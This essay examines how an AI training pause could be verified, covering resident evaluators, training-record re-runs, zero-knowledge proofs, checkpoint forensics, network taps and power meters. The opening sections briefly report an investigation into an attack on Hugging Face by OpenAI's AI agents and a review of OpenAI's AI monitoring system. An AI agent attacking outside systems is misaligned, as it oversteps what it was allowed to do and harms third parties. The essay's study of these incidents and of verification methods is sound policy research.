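One of their methods would be useful in a pause. To check whether they had most of the relevant transcripts, they picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. A pause inspector could similarly pick 100 random hours of chip time from a data centre's electricity records and look for a declared job to match each. If 3% of the chip time went to undeclared work, she would still have about a 5% chance of finding no gaps. In a data centre with 20,000 chips, 3% is 600 chips, which could finish a run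 at the draft treaty's limit in about seven weeks at 10^15 operations a second each and 40% utilisation. She would therefore need a larger sample or repeated checks, and electricity records that the operator couldn't alter.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they found much less reliable than human researchers. These agents ran on OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol, so the company's records didn't have to go to another AI developer. But some of the agents on the message board also ran on Sol. In a dispute between rival states, the verifier would probably not accept the prover's AI as the main reader of the evidence.

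### How an evaluator could leak secrets

The simplest way for information to leak is through an evaluator's memory or notes. During a separate review of OpenAI's monitoring system in July and August, OpenAI had someone accompany the two evaluators and lent them devices that never left the building, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. These precautions protect code better than they protect training methods, which an evaluator can remember. A non-disclosure agreement covers memories too, but a leak can only be punished if somebody discovers it.

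These safeguards also make the evaluators less independent. A company that controls their laptops may be able to see what they search for, and an employee may say less when an escort is listening. After the monitoring review, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't disclose those redactions on their own.

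A better way to handle redactions is to have an outside evaluator check them. METR (2025) read both the full and redacted versions of an Anthropic risk report and concluded that the redactions were justified on balance. Readers still had to trust METR, but they no longer had to rely only on the company hiding the information.

Employees who talk to evaluators face risks too. In October, OpenAI fired three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they thought they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One said his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators may learn less even if their formal access stays the same.

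An evaluator could also take what she knows to a competitor. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If the rule applied to whole organisations, METR couldn't serve both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it would probably have to apply to individuals instead. A cooling-off period would go further and ban an evaluator from joining a rival for a year or two after she leaves. By then, many of the training methods she remembered would be out of date.

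The drawback is that fewer experts would take the job. The inspected company could pay them during the ban, but then they would depend on it for money. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Under American law, some senior examiners must wait a year after leaving the regulator before they can work for a bank they recently examined. That rule is meant to stop them from going easy on a future employer, and it doesn't protect the bank's secrets from other banks. AI evaluators might need to be barred from working for both the company they inspected and its competitors, which would leave them with few places to work next.

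A hacker could steal secrets without the evaluator's help. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public AI models, and had later systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Keeping confidential records on the company's machines reduces the risk, but then the evaluators can't easily recheck their work after they leave. Even during the Hugging Face inquiry, the fuller set of transcripts arrived on the last visit, and the investigators couldn't repeat some of their earlier experiments.

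Finally, a government could pressure an evaluator. An American court can order someone who isn't a party to a lawsuit to hand over documents, and China's intelligence law requires citizens to assist the intelligence services. California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so an evaluator's notes could become evidence.

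Evaluators can protect themselves by keeping few notes, but they then have less evidence if the company disputes their findings. Drawing a team from several organisations or countries makes it harder for one government to dictate the report, but does less to prevent leaks, since each added member is another person a government could pressure. If the company can reject members, as Mother Jones reports OpenAI often can, even a mixed team may consist of people the company is comfortable with.

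### Evaluators the company doesn't choose

A law could remove some of this dependence. The Illinois law SB 315 provides for annual audits of AI developers from 2028. Anthropic backed it, and Amodei has since called for mandatory outside testing and for a government agency that could block dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

Annual visits would be too infrequent to enforce a pause. The data centre in the reporting example could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about forty days. An auditor might find traces of the run months later, when the model already existed.

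The resident inspectors at American nuclear plants would be a better model. Federal rules give them the same access as regular plant employees, subject to the usual security and safety checks. Plant owners pay fees that fund the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but the commission chooses the inspectors and publishes most of their findings. Inspectors normally have to move to another site after seven years, which makes it harder for them to become too friendly with the staff.

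An AI regulator could copy most of this, but it would need stronger rules about where resident inspectors can work next. A nuclear plant sells electricity and usually loses little if a competitor learns how it maintains its pumps, while an AI company would have much more to lose if an inspector took what she remembered to a competitor. A government enforcing a pause on its own companies could impose these employment rules by law.

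### Evaluators a foreign government would believe

Such evaluators would be much harder to use between rival states. METR may satisfy Anthropic and an American regulator, but Chinese officials would see an American organisation, subject to American courts, that the inspected company had invited in. They would probably want their own inspectors there, as the draft halt treaty proposes. Amodei wants outsiders in every leading AI company, but he also wants stronger protection against model theft and insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, so he seems unlikely to give Chinese officials access to Anthropic's systems.

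Evaluators from a neutral country might be acceptable to both sides. They would still need enough expertise to recognise disguised training, and the companies would worry about where the evaluators worked next.

A foreign government might still believe an evaluator who reports something embarrassing to the company. China has little reason to doubt METR's account of the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI had nothing to gain by exaggerating what its agents had done. But if METR reported that OpenAI had stopped training, China would want evidence it could check for itself, because OpenAI and the American government would both want China to believe the report.

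## Checking training records: weight snapshots, re-runs and zero-knowledge proofs

The model's weights change at every step of a training run, so they could give Chinese officials evidence to check for themselves. Someone with trustworthy samples of the weights in a data centre's chips could work out a lot about what the chips had been doing. Shavit (2023) designed a verification scheme around this idea in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind introduced in 2022. Training it took about 5.8 × 10^23 operations, a little over half of the draft halt treaty's limit.

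Shavit wanted governments to be able to detect forbidden training runs without seeing anyone's models, data or methods.

### From fingerprint to re-run

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers split its weights among many. In Shavit's scheme, software built into each chip would interrupt it at random moments, perhaps once every ten days on average. The software would then copy the chip's share of the weights to the owner's storage and calculate a fingerprint of the copy. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in innocent weights just before each copy.

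Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips. They would compare each chip's serial number with a register, look for signs of tampering and read the stored fingerprints. An owner of 100,000 chips might face about 770 checks a year if inspectors were looking for training runs of 10^25 operations, and many more if they were looking for smaller runs.

The owner has to account for every fingerprint with a record of the training run that produced it. The record contains the code and settings, the data in the order the model received it, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights that developers save during training. To test the record, the verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints and repeats the training from the earlier one to the later one. The result should closely match both the later checkpoint and the weights that the chip saved. The fingerprint prevents the owner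 from altering the chip's saved weights.

Repeating a whole training run would take as much computing power as the original, so the verifier re-runs only a few segments. She also has to accept near matches, because small differences in the hardware's arithmetic add up even when everyone is honest. She has to allow enough difference to avoid accusing honest developers, but not so much that a cheat can exploit it.

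### What the owner hands over

| Step | What the owner provides | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Registering chips | Serial numbers and owners' names | A directory that all the verifying governments trust |
| Saving weights | A fingerprint of the weights on each chip | The chip itself, or a server the verifier trusts |
| Inspecting chips | Physical access to the sampled chips and their logs | The owner's data centre, or a neutral site |
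| Declaring the record | Fingerprints of the code, settings, data and checkpoints; possibly the distance between checkpoints | The verifier |
| Re-running segments | The actual code, data and checkpoints for those segments | Only a sealed group of chips that both sides trust, which gives a pass or a fail |
| Checking the rules | The final weights and a sample of the data | The same sealed chips, which give only the agreed results |

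If everything works, nobody on the verifier's side sees the model, the data or the code. The verifier may also need the program that ran on a chip, to find out which part of the memory held the weights. Shavit suggests examining the program under similar protection.

The fingerprints could still reveal roughly how large the data set is, because the owner would submit one for every item of training data and a rival could count them. If she also knew how many operations the training used, she could estimate the model's size, as in the reporting example. She could also fingerprint well-known web pages and look for matches, which would reveal part of the data recipe. This would work only if she divided and processed the text exactly as the developer had, and the owner could prevent it by mixing a random string into each item before fingerprinting it. The distance between checkpoints might also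 give a rival hints about how quickly the developer adjusted the weights at each stage.

The archive of records could be a bigger danger. An inspector can't tell from one chip's fingerprint whether it came from a large run or a small one, so the owner has to keep records of every run on the sampled chips until the verifier has checked them. A hundred checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model take up about 200 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Developers already save checkpoints, but they can currently delete them. Under this scheme, they would have to keep them until the check, which would put nearly everything a thief would want in one place.

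Shavit presented the scheme as a list of problems to solve, and at least one of them would leave a large gap in the enforcement of a pause. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and he knew of no simple way to distinguish it from training. Until somebody finds one, the verifier would have to exempt some chips. She could then rule out forbidden runs only on the chips that the owner let her monitor.

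Checking would be easier in some ways if the pause let developers keep serving existing models. A chip that serves a finished model holds the same weights every day, so its fingerprints should repeat as long as the operator doesn't rearrange the memory. The operator could match them to a model from before the pause without explaining how it was trained. But developers can fine-tune a model by leaving its original weights unchanged and training a small set of added numbers, which the repeated fingerprints might not show. An operator could also hide a forbidden model in memory that the software didn't copy.

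### Catching a false record

The scheme also needs a way to recognise a false record. A developer with a forbidden model could invent a permitted training run that seemed to lead to the same weights. Most crudely, it could claim that the weights an inspector found were the random numbers the run started with. Researchers had already designed tests for a related problem, proving who had trained a model, and others had found ways to fool those tests. A developer hiding a forbidden run would be harder to catch than the cheats those researchers had in mind, because it would know the true record and might spend more on the forgery than on the training.

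In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tested several methods for detecting forged training records. They gave the verifier all the training data, code and checkpoints, assumed she could be trusted to keep these safe, and left confidentiality to future work.

One test relies on the fact that a model predicts a passage unusually well just after training on it. The paper measures this as

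memorisation = average loss on passages kept out of training − loss on this passage

where the loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts the text. Suppose the average loss on the unused passages is 3.2 throughout. If a passage has a loss of 3.2 before the model trains on it, 2.9 straight afterwards and 3.1 some time later, its memorisation score goes from 0 to 0.3 and then back down to 0.1. When a developer falsely claims to have used the passage at a certain point, no peak appears there.

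Another safeguard prevents the developer from choosing whichever starting weights and data order suit it. A program calculates a fingerprint of the whole data set, and this fingerprint, together with a random number, determines both. Changing a single character of the data gives a completely different order, so if a developer later claimed to have used different data, its checkpoints wouldn't match that claim.

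Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. They also looked for the memorisation pattern in three Pythia models with 70 million to a billion parameters. The pattern was clearer in larger models but seemed weaker near the end of training.

The tests caught a record that joined two separate runs to hide the early part of one. They also caught checkpoints the researchers had made by averaging two real ones, and cases in which training had skipped as little as 5% of the data claimed for a segment. The verifier needed to test only 1% of the data to catch these last two. The new tests would take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any re-runs.

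Secret extra training matters most for a pause, but the memorisation test can't detect it because the verifier doesn't have the hidden data. The researchers did detect it by re-running the affected segment of training. When they added either 5% more data in the form of computer code or 50% more text of the same kind as the rest, the re-run ended up noticeably far from the reported checkpoint. An unusually large change in the weights showed which segment to re-run.

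But a developer could escape detection by adding a modest amount of data to only a few segments. He might also hide the change by temporarily training with smaller adjustments than he reported. The protection against invented data doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of the training data during the run and nobody can commit to it beforehand. This is a serious gap now that leading developers do so much reinforcement learning.

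The experiments were also tiny. The GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10^18 operations by the rule of thumb in the reporting example, roughly 1/150,000 of the draft treaty's limit. The results are encouraging, but they provide little evidence about whether a well-funded company could fool the tests on a full-sized model. Two years later, Baker and colleagues still listed detecting data and code designed to fool partial re-runs as a problem researchers had to solve.

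### A record that is nearly a recipe

A verifier can test the record because it contains what she needs to repeat the training, but a thief could also use it to do so. The last checkpoint is the finished model. The code and settings contain the training methods, and the ordered data shows which sources the developer used and when. A rival with the full record could also train a different model from an earlier checkpoint, without paying for the first part of the run. The record would show a thief how to train a model on the kind of machines described in Ding's files.

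Showing the verifier less data only partly protects private information. The memorisation tests need only a small sample of the data, but they use checkpoints from the whole run, and each checkpoint is a working model at some stage of its training. To re-run a segment, the verifier also needs all of that segment's data.

Choi and colleagues suggest a variation in which the developer re-runs a segment on its own machines and saves checkpoints closer together. The verifier then picks a smaller piece, and they repeat this until the piece is small enough for her to check. She would need fewer chips, but she would still handle complete copies of the weights. Choi and colleagues therefore suggest, as Shavit does, running the checks on sealed machines that both sides trust.

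### Could zero-knowledge proofs replace the record?

With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer could keep the record private. It would commit to the data, the starting weights and the finished model, and prove that the declared training method leads from the starting weights to the finished ones in the declared number of steps. The verifier could then work out how many operations the training took. A good proof is also much harder to fake than a pass on the memorisation tests, because faking one would mean breaking well-studied cryptography.

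Even a perfect proof would cover only the run it described, so the verifier would still have to account for the company's other chips.

The proofs are also extremely slow, because the developer's computer has to turn all the arithmetic into equations that someone else can check. More data makes them even slower. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes an early system, VeriML, in which the amount of computation rises in proportion to the number of examples the model processes at once.

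*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares several earlier systems. The largest model any of them handled was an image-recognition network with 10.1 million parameters, and one system, Kaizen, took 882 seconds to prove one step of that network's training. At that speed, proving the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 experiment would take about six months, and GPT-2 has twelve times as many parameters as the image network.

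Fine-tuning is easier to prove if the developer trains only a small set of added numbers. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that proving each step takes 17 to 31 seconds, depending on how many numbers the developer adds. Ten thousand steps would therefore take about two to three and a half days to prove, and a laptop could check the final proof in less than a fifth of a second. This might help a government enforce a limit on fine-tuning existing models, but it wouldn't show how the original model was trained.

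Liang and colleagues think that proving the full training of a large language model would take too much computation to be practical. They propose instead to prove how well the finished model performs. The developer first commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves the model's score on it. Because the commitment comes first, the developer can't adjust the model to suit the text.

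The estimated proving time for a 512-token passage is 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These estimates are sums of the times measured for individual operations on artificial inputs. The whole process was not run on a real model.

I estimate roughly that the chip that produced the proof could run the 13-billion-parameter model on the same passage in about a tenth of a second, so the proof takes around a thousand times as long. If the same ratio applied to training, the data centre that could reach the draft treaty's limit in fourteen hours would need about nineteen months to prove what it had done. The ratio may well be different for training, and proving time grew more slowly than model size in the measurements. Still, if every developer had to wait nineteen months for a proof, the halt would come close to a ban.

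A score is also weak evidence in a pause because it doesn't show when the developer trained the model or how many operations the training took. A cheating developer could commit to an old, weaker model and keep the new one secret. The verifier could partly prevent this by matching the committed weights to fingerprints from the chips. Liang and colleagues also mention proofs that a particular answer came from a committed model. An operator could use these to show that it was serving a model from before the pause, at least for the answers that came with proofs.

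These proofs don't hide everything either. In Liang and colleagues' system, the auditor has to know the model's architecture, including its dimensions and the kinds of calculation in each layer. Anthropic's employees reportedly aren't allowed to share such details even with the METR researchers working in their offices. A proof could in principle hide the architecture too, but it would probably take even more computation.

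For now, re-running parts of the training on sealed machines looks much more practical for large models than zero-knowledge proofs. The proofs could still be useful for verifying small facts. For example, Shavit suggests using one to confirm the distance between two checkpoints without revealing their contents.

### What the weights reveal about the chips

Weights can also reveal something about the hardware used to produce them. On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published a study of Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. He calls the method "checkpoint forensics", according to Fakti.bg. He found signs that six of the models had started out on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American companies need a licence to export to China.

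Before training begins, a program fills the model with seemingly random numbers, which it calculates from a single starting number, the seed. A chip divides this job among many small workers. The number of workers depends on the type of chip, so the arrangement of the numbers does too. *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (Kasanmascheff) gives a simplified example in which the first of 48 workers fills positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 workers, the first puts the same numbers in positions 1, 41 and 81.

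Training changes most of a model's random starting weights but leaves a few alone, such as those for symbols that never appeared in the training data. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seeds and chip layouts for ones that reproduced the unchanged weights. He then tested the best matches on weights he hadn't used in the search.

A real Blackwell chip exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which an older Nvidia H100 couldn't do. For the earlier DeepSeek-V3, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values that the researchers tested, while the Blackwell chip failed, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). DePue also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had said which hardware they used, and the results agreed every time.

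The six models came from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. The study also estimated that the five largest runs needed about 12,000 Blackwell chips, but that estimate is much less certain because it depends on guesses about how long training took and how efficiently the chips worked.

No one can tell from the surviving numbers where the chips were, who owned them or whether anyone had broken the export rules. A Chinese company could have rented them abroad. It could also have created the starting weights on one type of chip and trained the model on another. According to the study, as quoted in The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, the evidence "supports, without proving, the inference that Blackwell also performed the training".

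An AMD chip with some of its processing units switched off can produce the same arrangement. DePue ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and thought it very unlikely for the other five.

The Vanguard found no comment from the four companies in the sources it reviewed. The main criticism so far is that outsiders have checked little of the work. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* cites a 14 November analysis that found that the public code covered only five sets of weights and that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. DePue said senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had independently checked the results, but he didn't name them. The 24 known cases make the basic method fairly convincing, though the claims about individual models still need independent checks.

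The draft treaty's technical body could demand copies of models and run the same analysis. If a country had declared only older chips, a model with Blackwell's arrangement would be a good reason to look for undeclared chips. But a company that handed over a model for a safety test might also reveal which hardware it had obtained. Parts added to a model later can also carry traces of the hardware used. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code has weights from the older generation of chips but contains a small part that matches Blackwell, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*. Its weights may therefore reveal roughly when the company upgraded its hardware.

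Now that the method is public, developers can avoid leaving this trace by creating the starting weights on an older chip or with a program that arranges the numbers identically on every chip. The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release* reports that, before the study, a senior American official told Reuters he expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of American chips from a forthcoming model. A verifier therefore shouldn't treat a missing trace as evidence that a company had no Blackwell chips.

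## Network taps and power meters in data centres

A verifier could attach her own devices to a data centre, either network taps, which copy or fingerprint the data passing along the cables between machines, or meters, which measure the current each chip draws. She then wouldn't have to rely on traces that a developer can remove from a model's weights. But the cables carry customers' prompts and sometimes model weights, so the owner needs to be sure that she can't read what her taps record.

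The working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes how this could work between two rival states. As a worst case, Cankaya assumes that the prover's government and companies conspire to cheat and that the verifier's conspire to steal. The equipment should work with existing chips, take weeks or months to deploy, and cost less than a tenth as much as the hardware it monitors.

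### One request, from the cable to the verdict

Suppose a pause lets a data centre keep serving its existing models, and a customer asks one of them to summarise a contract. The request arrives along a cable that connects a group of chips to the outside world. The verifier's tap on that cable receives the contract mixed with other customers' requests and routine maintenance traffic. The tap divides this stream into small groups of packets (the bundles in which networks send data) and calculates a fingerprint of each group. It does the same for the summary, which goes back along the same cable.

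Only the fingerprints leave the data centre. They are commitments, so the verifier can't read the contract from them, and the owner can't alter his records later without the records and fingerprints failing to match. The owner keeps the plain records and a list of which fingerprints belong to which request.

Later, the verifier picks some fingerprints at random and sends them to an evaluation environment, a sealed computer facility inside the owner's data centre. The owner has to supply the matching records. Computers in the facility check the records against the fingerprints, put the request back together and re-execute it by running the declared model on the same contract to see whether it produces the same summary. They also check that the pause allows this model. If all the checks succeed, the verifier learns only that those fingerprints passed.

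An owner who can't produce a matching record fails the check. If the re-run gives a different summary, the owner may have lied about the model, or the equipment may have malfunctioned, so the two sides have to investigate.

Re-execution only works if the computers repeat the arithmetic closely enough. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total and occasionally change a word in the answer. The owner therefore has to record details such as the type of chip, the software version and how many requests the chip processed together. One critic of Cankaya's draft thought that making all of a company's software exactly repeatable would be a nightmare. Cankaya replied that much of the software for serving models already gives identical results under identical conditions. The critic accepted this for inference but not for training, which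 is harder to re-run.

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the re-run, so that no device belonging to the verifier would handle the plain records. These proofs are far too slow for a whole training run, but random sampling reduces the amount of computation that has to be proved. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one chip to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 28 chips could produce 3,000 proofs a day. Cankaya estimates that a model a hundred times larger would need about ten times as much work per proof. Nobody has yet worked out how to reproduce an AI chip's exact rounding efficiently inside such a proof.

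### Why neither side has to trust the other's chips

The two sides probably couldn't agree on a chip that both trusted. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding or moving any circuits. The change is nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and according to Cankaya they succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

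In Cankaya's solution, each side uses its own machines and checks what the other's machines send. They do this with optical splitters, which can be as simple as glass fibres fused together so that the light goes two ways. An inspector can examine one under a microscope. A splitter on the tap's outgoing cable gives the owner a copy of everything the tap sends to the verifier. The owner calculates the same fingerprints from his own records, so he would notice if the tap sent anything else.

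A tap rigged to leak information could still do so through the timing of its output, for example by pausing briefly for a zero and longer for a one. To prevent this, a device belonging to the owner receives the fingerprints and sends them on at regular or random intervals. That device could alter the fingerprints, so a second splitter gives the verifier's tap a copy of what the device sends.

The evaluation environment contains at least three sets of computers: one that the owner trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. Every set receives the same records, and a result leaves the environment only if all the sets agree on it. Re-running a large model requires fast chips that are too complicated to inspect fully. A small, simple device therefore gives the fast chip the prompt but withholds the answer that the owner claims the model produced, so the chip can't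 fake a match.

None of this works if somebody can secretly run another cable out of the building. Cankaya assumes that guards, cameras or sensors constantly monitor the outside of the site, the taps' cables, everyone who enters and what they touch. Other sensors would detect suspicious radio signals or sounds. Inspectors would also pick optical parts at random and take some to a laboratory.

These people would learn a lot about the building's layout, network and security, whatever happened to the data. They could also leak information themselves, so Cankaya suggests teams of inspectors from different backgrounds who watch each other. Cankaya leaves the search for undeclared data centres to other methods.

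### A gateway between the data centre and the outside world

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) design a gateway that taps the connection between a data centre and the outside world. It is mainly meant to stop the owner from secretly sending out the results of forbidden work. The owner could otherwise hide messages in parts of a packet whose contents don't matter, or in the order in which packets leave, so the gateway overwrites those parts and releases packets on a fixed schedule.

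Some of the spare parts need random numbers, and anyone who chose them alone could hide a message in them. The two sides choose them together, much as two people could toss a coin by post. Each person writes "heads" or "tails" and sends it to the other in a sealed envelope. They open the envelopes only after both have arrived, and the result is heads if the words match and tails if they don't. Neither can control the result as long as the other chooses at random.

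Cankaya and colleagues had simulated the gateway but not built it. Their Python code processed about 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion, roughly 2,600 times as many. They expect specialised hardware to close this gap, since other researchers have already built devices that clean up traffic at 100 billion bits a second. The German stock exchange also uses taps to record its trading traffic. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya is less sure about the much faster links between chips, where it isn't yet clear whether optical splitters would work.

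As with other guessable data, the fingerprints can reveal short messages. Chatbots often send an answer one token at a time, and there are only about 200,000 possible tokens. If the tap fingerprinted each token separately, the verifier could look up each one and reconstruct the answer. Fingerprinting several tokens together makes this much harder. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a single specialised chip could guess about seven tokens of ordinary text in a month, assuming about 1,000 likely choices for each token. Under the same assumptions, guessing ten tokens would take about 160 million years. A standard form letter of any length would still be easy to guess, unless the packet also contained something unpredictable, such as the exact time.

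The number of fingerprints also reveals how busy the service is. Suppose each fingerprint covers a hundred packets, and each packet contains one token. A data centre with 100,000 chips might produce two million fingerprints a second at full capacity, and a competitor who counted them could estimate the company's sales. The tap could hide this by making one fingerprint for everything sent in each second. But to open one of these fingerprints, the owner would have to put everything sent in that second into the evaluation environment, including many customers' conversations.

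A cheating owner could exploit the largest remaining gap by hiding data in the small variations that re-execution has to tolerate. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this at a tenth of a bit per token. A data centre with 200,000 chips could produce 400 million tokens a second, so its owner could smuggle out 40 million bits a second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. More exact re-execution would shrink this gap. It would also help protect the owner's secrets, because a thief trying to steal weights in the same way would find it harder.

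### What random checks can catch, and what can leak out

Suppose 0.1% of the records show forbidden work, and the computers recognise it whenever they open one. The chance that a random record is innocent is 0.999. If the verifier has 3,000 records opened, the chance that at least one is guilty is

1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.95

This 95% doesn't depend on the size of the data centre. In Cankaya's example, 200,000 chips handle about 17 billion requests a day, and the 3,000 checked are a tiny fraction of those. To be likely to pass a day's checks, a cheat would need to keep forbidden requests much rarer than one in a thousand. If only one in a million were forbidden, which is still 17,000 a day, a day's checks would have a 0.3% chance of finding one. After a year of daily checks, the chance would be about two-thirds.

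False alarms make this less reassuring. If the computers wrongly failed one innocent record in a thousand, the verifier would get about three false alarms a day, and an owner who cheated on 0.1% of requests would add about three real ones. If both sides had grown used to malfunctions, the owner could also blame the real alarms on those. Commenters on the draft made a similar objection, especially to checks in which an AI system judges what a customer used the model for. False alarms are easier to avoid when the check only has to identify which model produced an answer, and such a check might be enough for a pause on training.

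Random checks also can't find work that leaves no record, such as training that stays among the chips and sends nothing past the tap. To detect it, the verifier would have to notice that the declared work doesn't account for all the chips' time, or use other evidence, such as the chips' power use.

The evaluation environment could leak secrets through its answers. Each pass or fail carries one bit of information, so in the worst case, a verifier who had secretly taken control of the answers could leak 3,000 bits a day through 3,000 checks. A one-kilobyte secret contains 8,000 bits and would leak in about three days. That is around 170 words, enough to describe a useful training trick. A one-terabyte model contains eight trillion bits and would take more than seven million years. Limiting answers to pass or fail therefore protects model weights extremely well but protects algorithmic secrets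 much less.

The other computers make this attack harder, because their answers wouldn't match a false one, so it wouldn't get out. But the verifier's machine could deliberately cause a fault, and the missing answer would be a signal. Cankaya counts this as one bit per fault and suggests that the two sides agree on how many faults to tolerate. A fault could leak more than one bit, because which check the machine spoils also carries information. With 3,000 checks and one fault allowed each day, that is more than eleven bits per fault. The one-kilobyte secret would then take almost two years to leak, by which time it might be out of date.

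Even one bit can be valuable if a rival already knows what to ask. If Chinese engineers were deciding whether to spend six months on a new training method, they would be very interested to know whether an American company used it.

### What a chip's power use reveals

During training, a chip's electricity use drops briefly at regular intervals, because each update to the weights mostly involves moving numbers in and out of memory. Inference doesn't update the weights, so it doesn't produce these drops.

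Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. During each recording, the chip was training or running one of seventeen language models, or doing something unrelated to AI. They trained a program to tell these activities apart and tested it on models left out of its training. They also tried to disguise training as inference by changing its rhythm or mixing it with ordinary work.

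They compare their results with those of Rahman and Tajdari, who used readings from the chip's own software. Those readings need no extra equipment, but the operator controls the software and could send false ones.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded an H200 doing permitted work and had the program flag anything else, rather than teaching it what training looks like. The verifier therefore doesn't have to anticipate every way of disguising training.

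| Study | Ordinary use | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and other work | At least 99% caught for three disguises; 48–88% for the hardest, rising to at least 98% with an extra test |
| Rahman and Tajdari | About 98% accuracy | About 43% caught for the hardest disguise |
| Kimpson | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | At least 99.9% of five-second windows caught; all 188 hidden training sessions detected in a day-long test |

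The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so anyone using them to cheat would need more chips or more time.

These are good results for such a young field, but both studies that used outside sensors tested only one chip, and Kimpson's language model had only 168 million parameters. In a data centre with 20,000 chips, an error rate of 3% would mean the program was wrong about roughly 600 of them at any time. That many chips could finish a run at the draft treaty's limit in about seven weeks. One false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would add up to about 2,300 an hour across the data centre, though the 8.8-hour figure is very uncertain because it comes from a single alarm. The verifier would have to look for patterns across many chips instead of investigating every alarm.

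Kimpson's method also depends on the recordings of permitted work showing only permitted work. If the operator secretly runs training while the verifier is recording, the program may treat later training as normal. Running some known training as a test exposes some of these failures but not all. Kimpson also didn't test the program against an operator who kept adjusting the disguise to avoid detection.

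A meter on the whole site would be much less intrusive than one on every chip. Thousands of chips that train together tend to speed up and slow down together, and this pattern could show up in the site's total power use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) explores this idea, but only with simulated data, because real recordings weren't available.

The same measurements could reveal more than the verifier needs. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which researchers recovered a model's structure, and even some weights, from physical signals such as a chip's magnetic field. Others studied models that send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, called experts. The choice of experts depends so heavily on the text that the researchers could use it to reconstruct what users wrote. These researchers all had different or more detailed signals than a clamp on a power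 cable provides, so they haven't shown that a power meter would reveal a customer's prompt. Their results still give an owner reason not to share raw recordings from inside its servers with a rival.

A slower meter might expose less private information. Gargiulo and Kulp took ten million readings a second, but their program worked almost as well when they cut this rate by a factor of 256. The two sides could agree on the slowest meter that still detects training. They could also seal the meter in a box that shows only whether the meter has detected training, like the information barriers designed for inspecting warheads. Kimpson instead assumes that the verifier receives the full recording.

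Network traffic has similar patterns, because chips exchange large updates when they train together but not when they serve customers. The number of chips exchanging updates could indicate the size of the training cluster. Encryption hides the contents of packets but not necessarily their size or timing, and the size of an encrypted token may suggest the length of the word.

### Encrypted cables and customers' prompts

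Companies encrypt traffic inside their data centres so that a thief who taps a cable gets nothing useful. A verifier's tap has the same physical access as a thief's, so it is hard to protect against theft while still allowing verification.

The simplest place for the gateway is just after the point where traffic is decrypted. But the verifier's device would then handle readable prompts, and the company would have to leave part of its network unencrypted. Cankaya and colleagues also describe a gateway that fingerprints the encrypted traffic while the owner keeps the keys. If the verifier picks a fingerprint, the evaluation environment decrypts the matching record with the right key.

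Fingerprinting encrypted traffic seems much safer between rival states, because a sabotaged gateway would have little worth stealing. But the owner would have to keep the encryption keys, which systems often discard after each conversation so that a spy who recorded the traffic can't decrypt it later. If the stored keys were stolen, months of old traffic could be exposed. An owner who chose the keys alone could also hide messages in them, so the two sides might have to generate them together.

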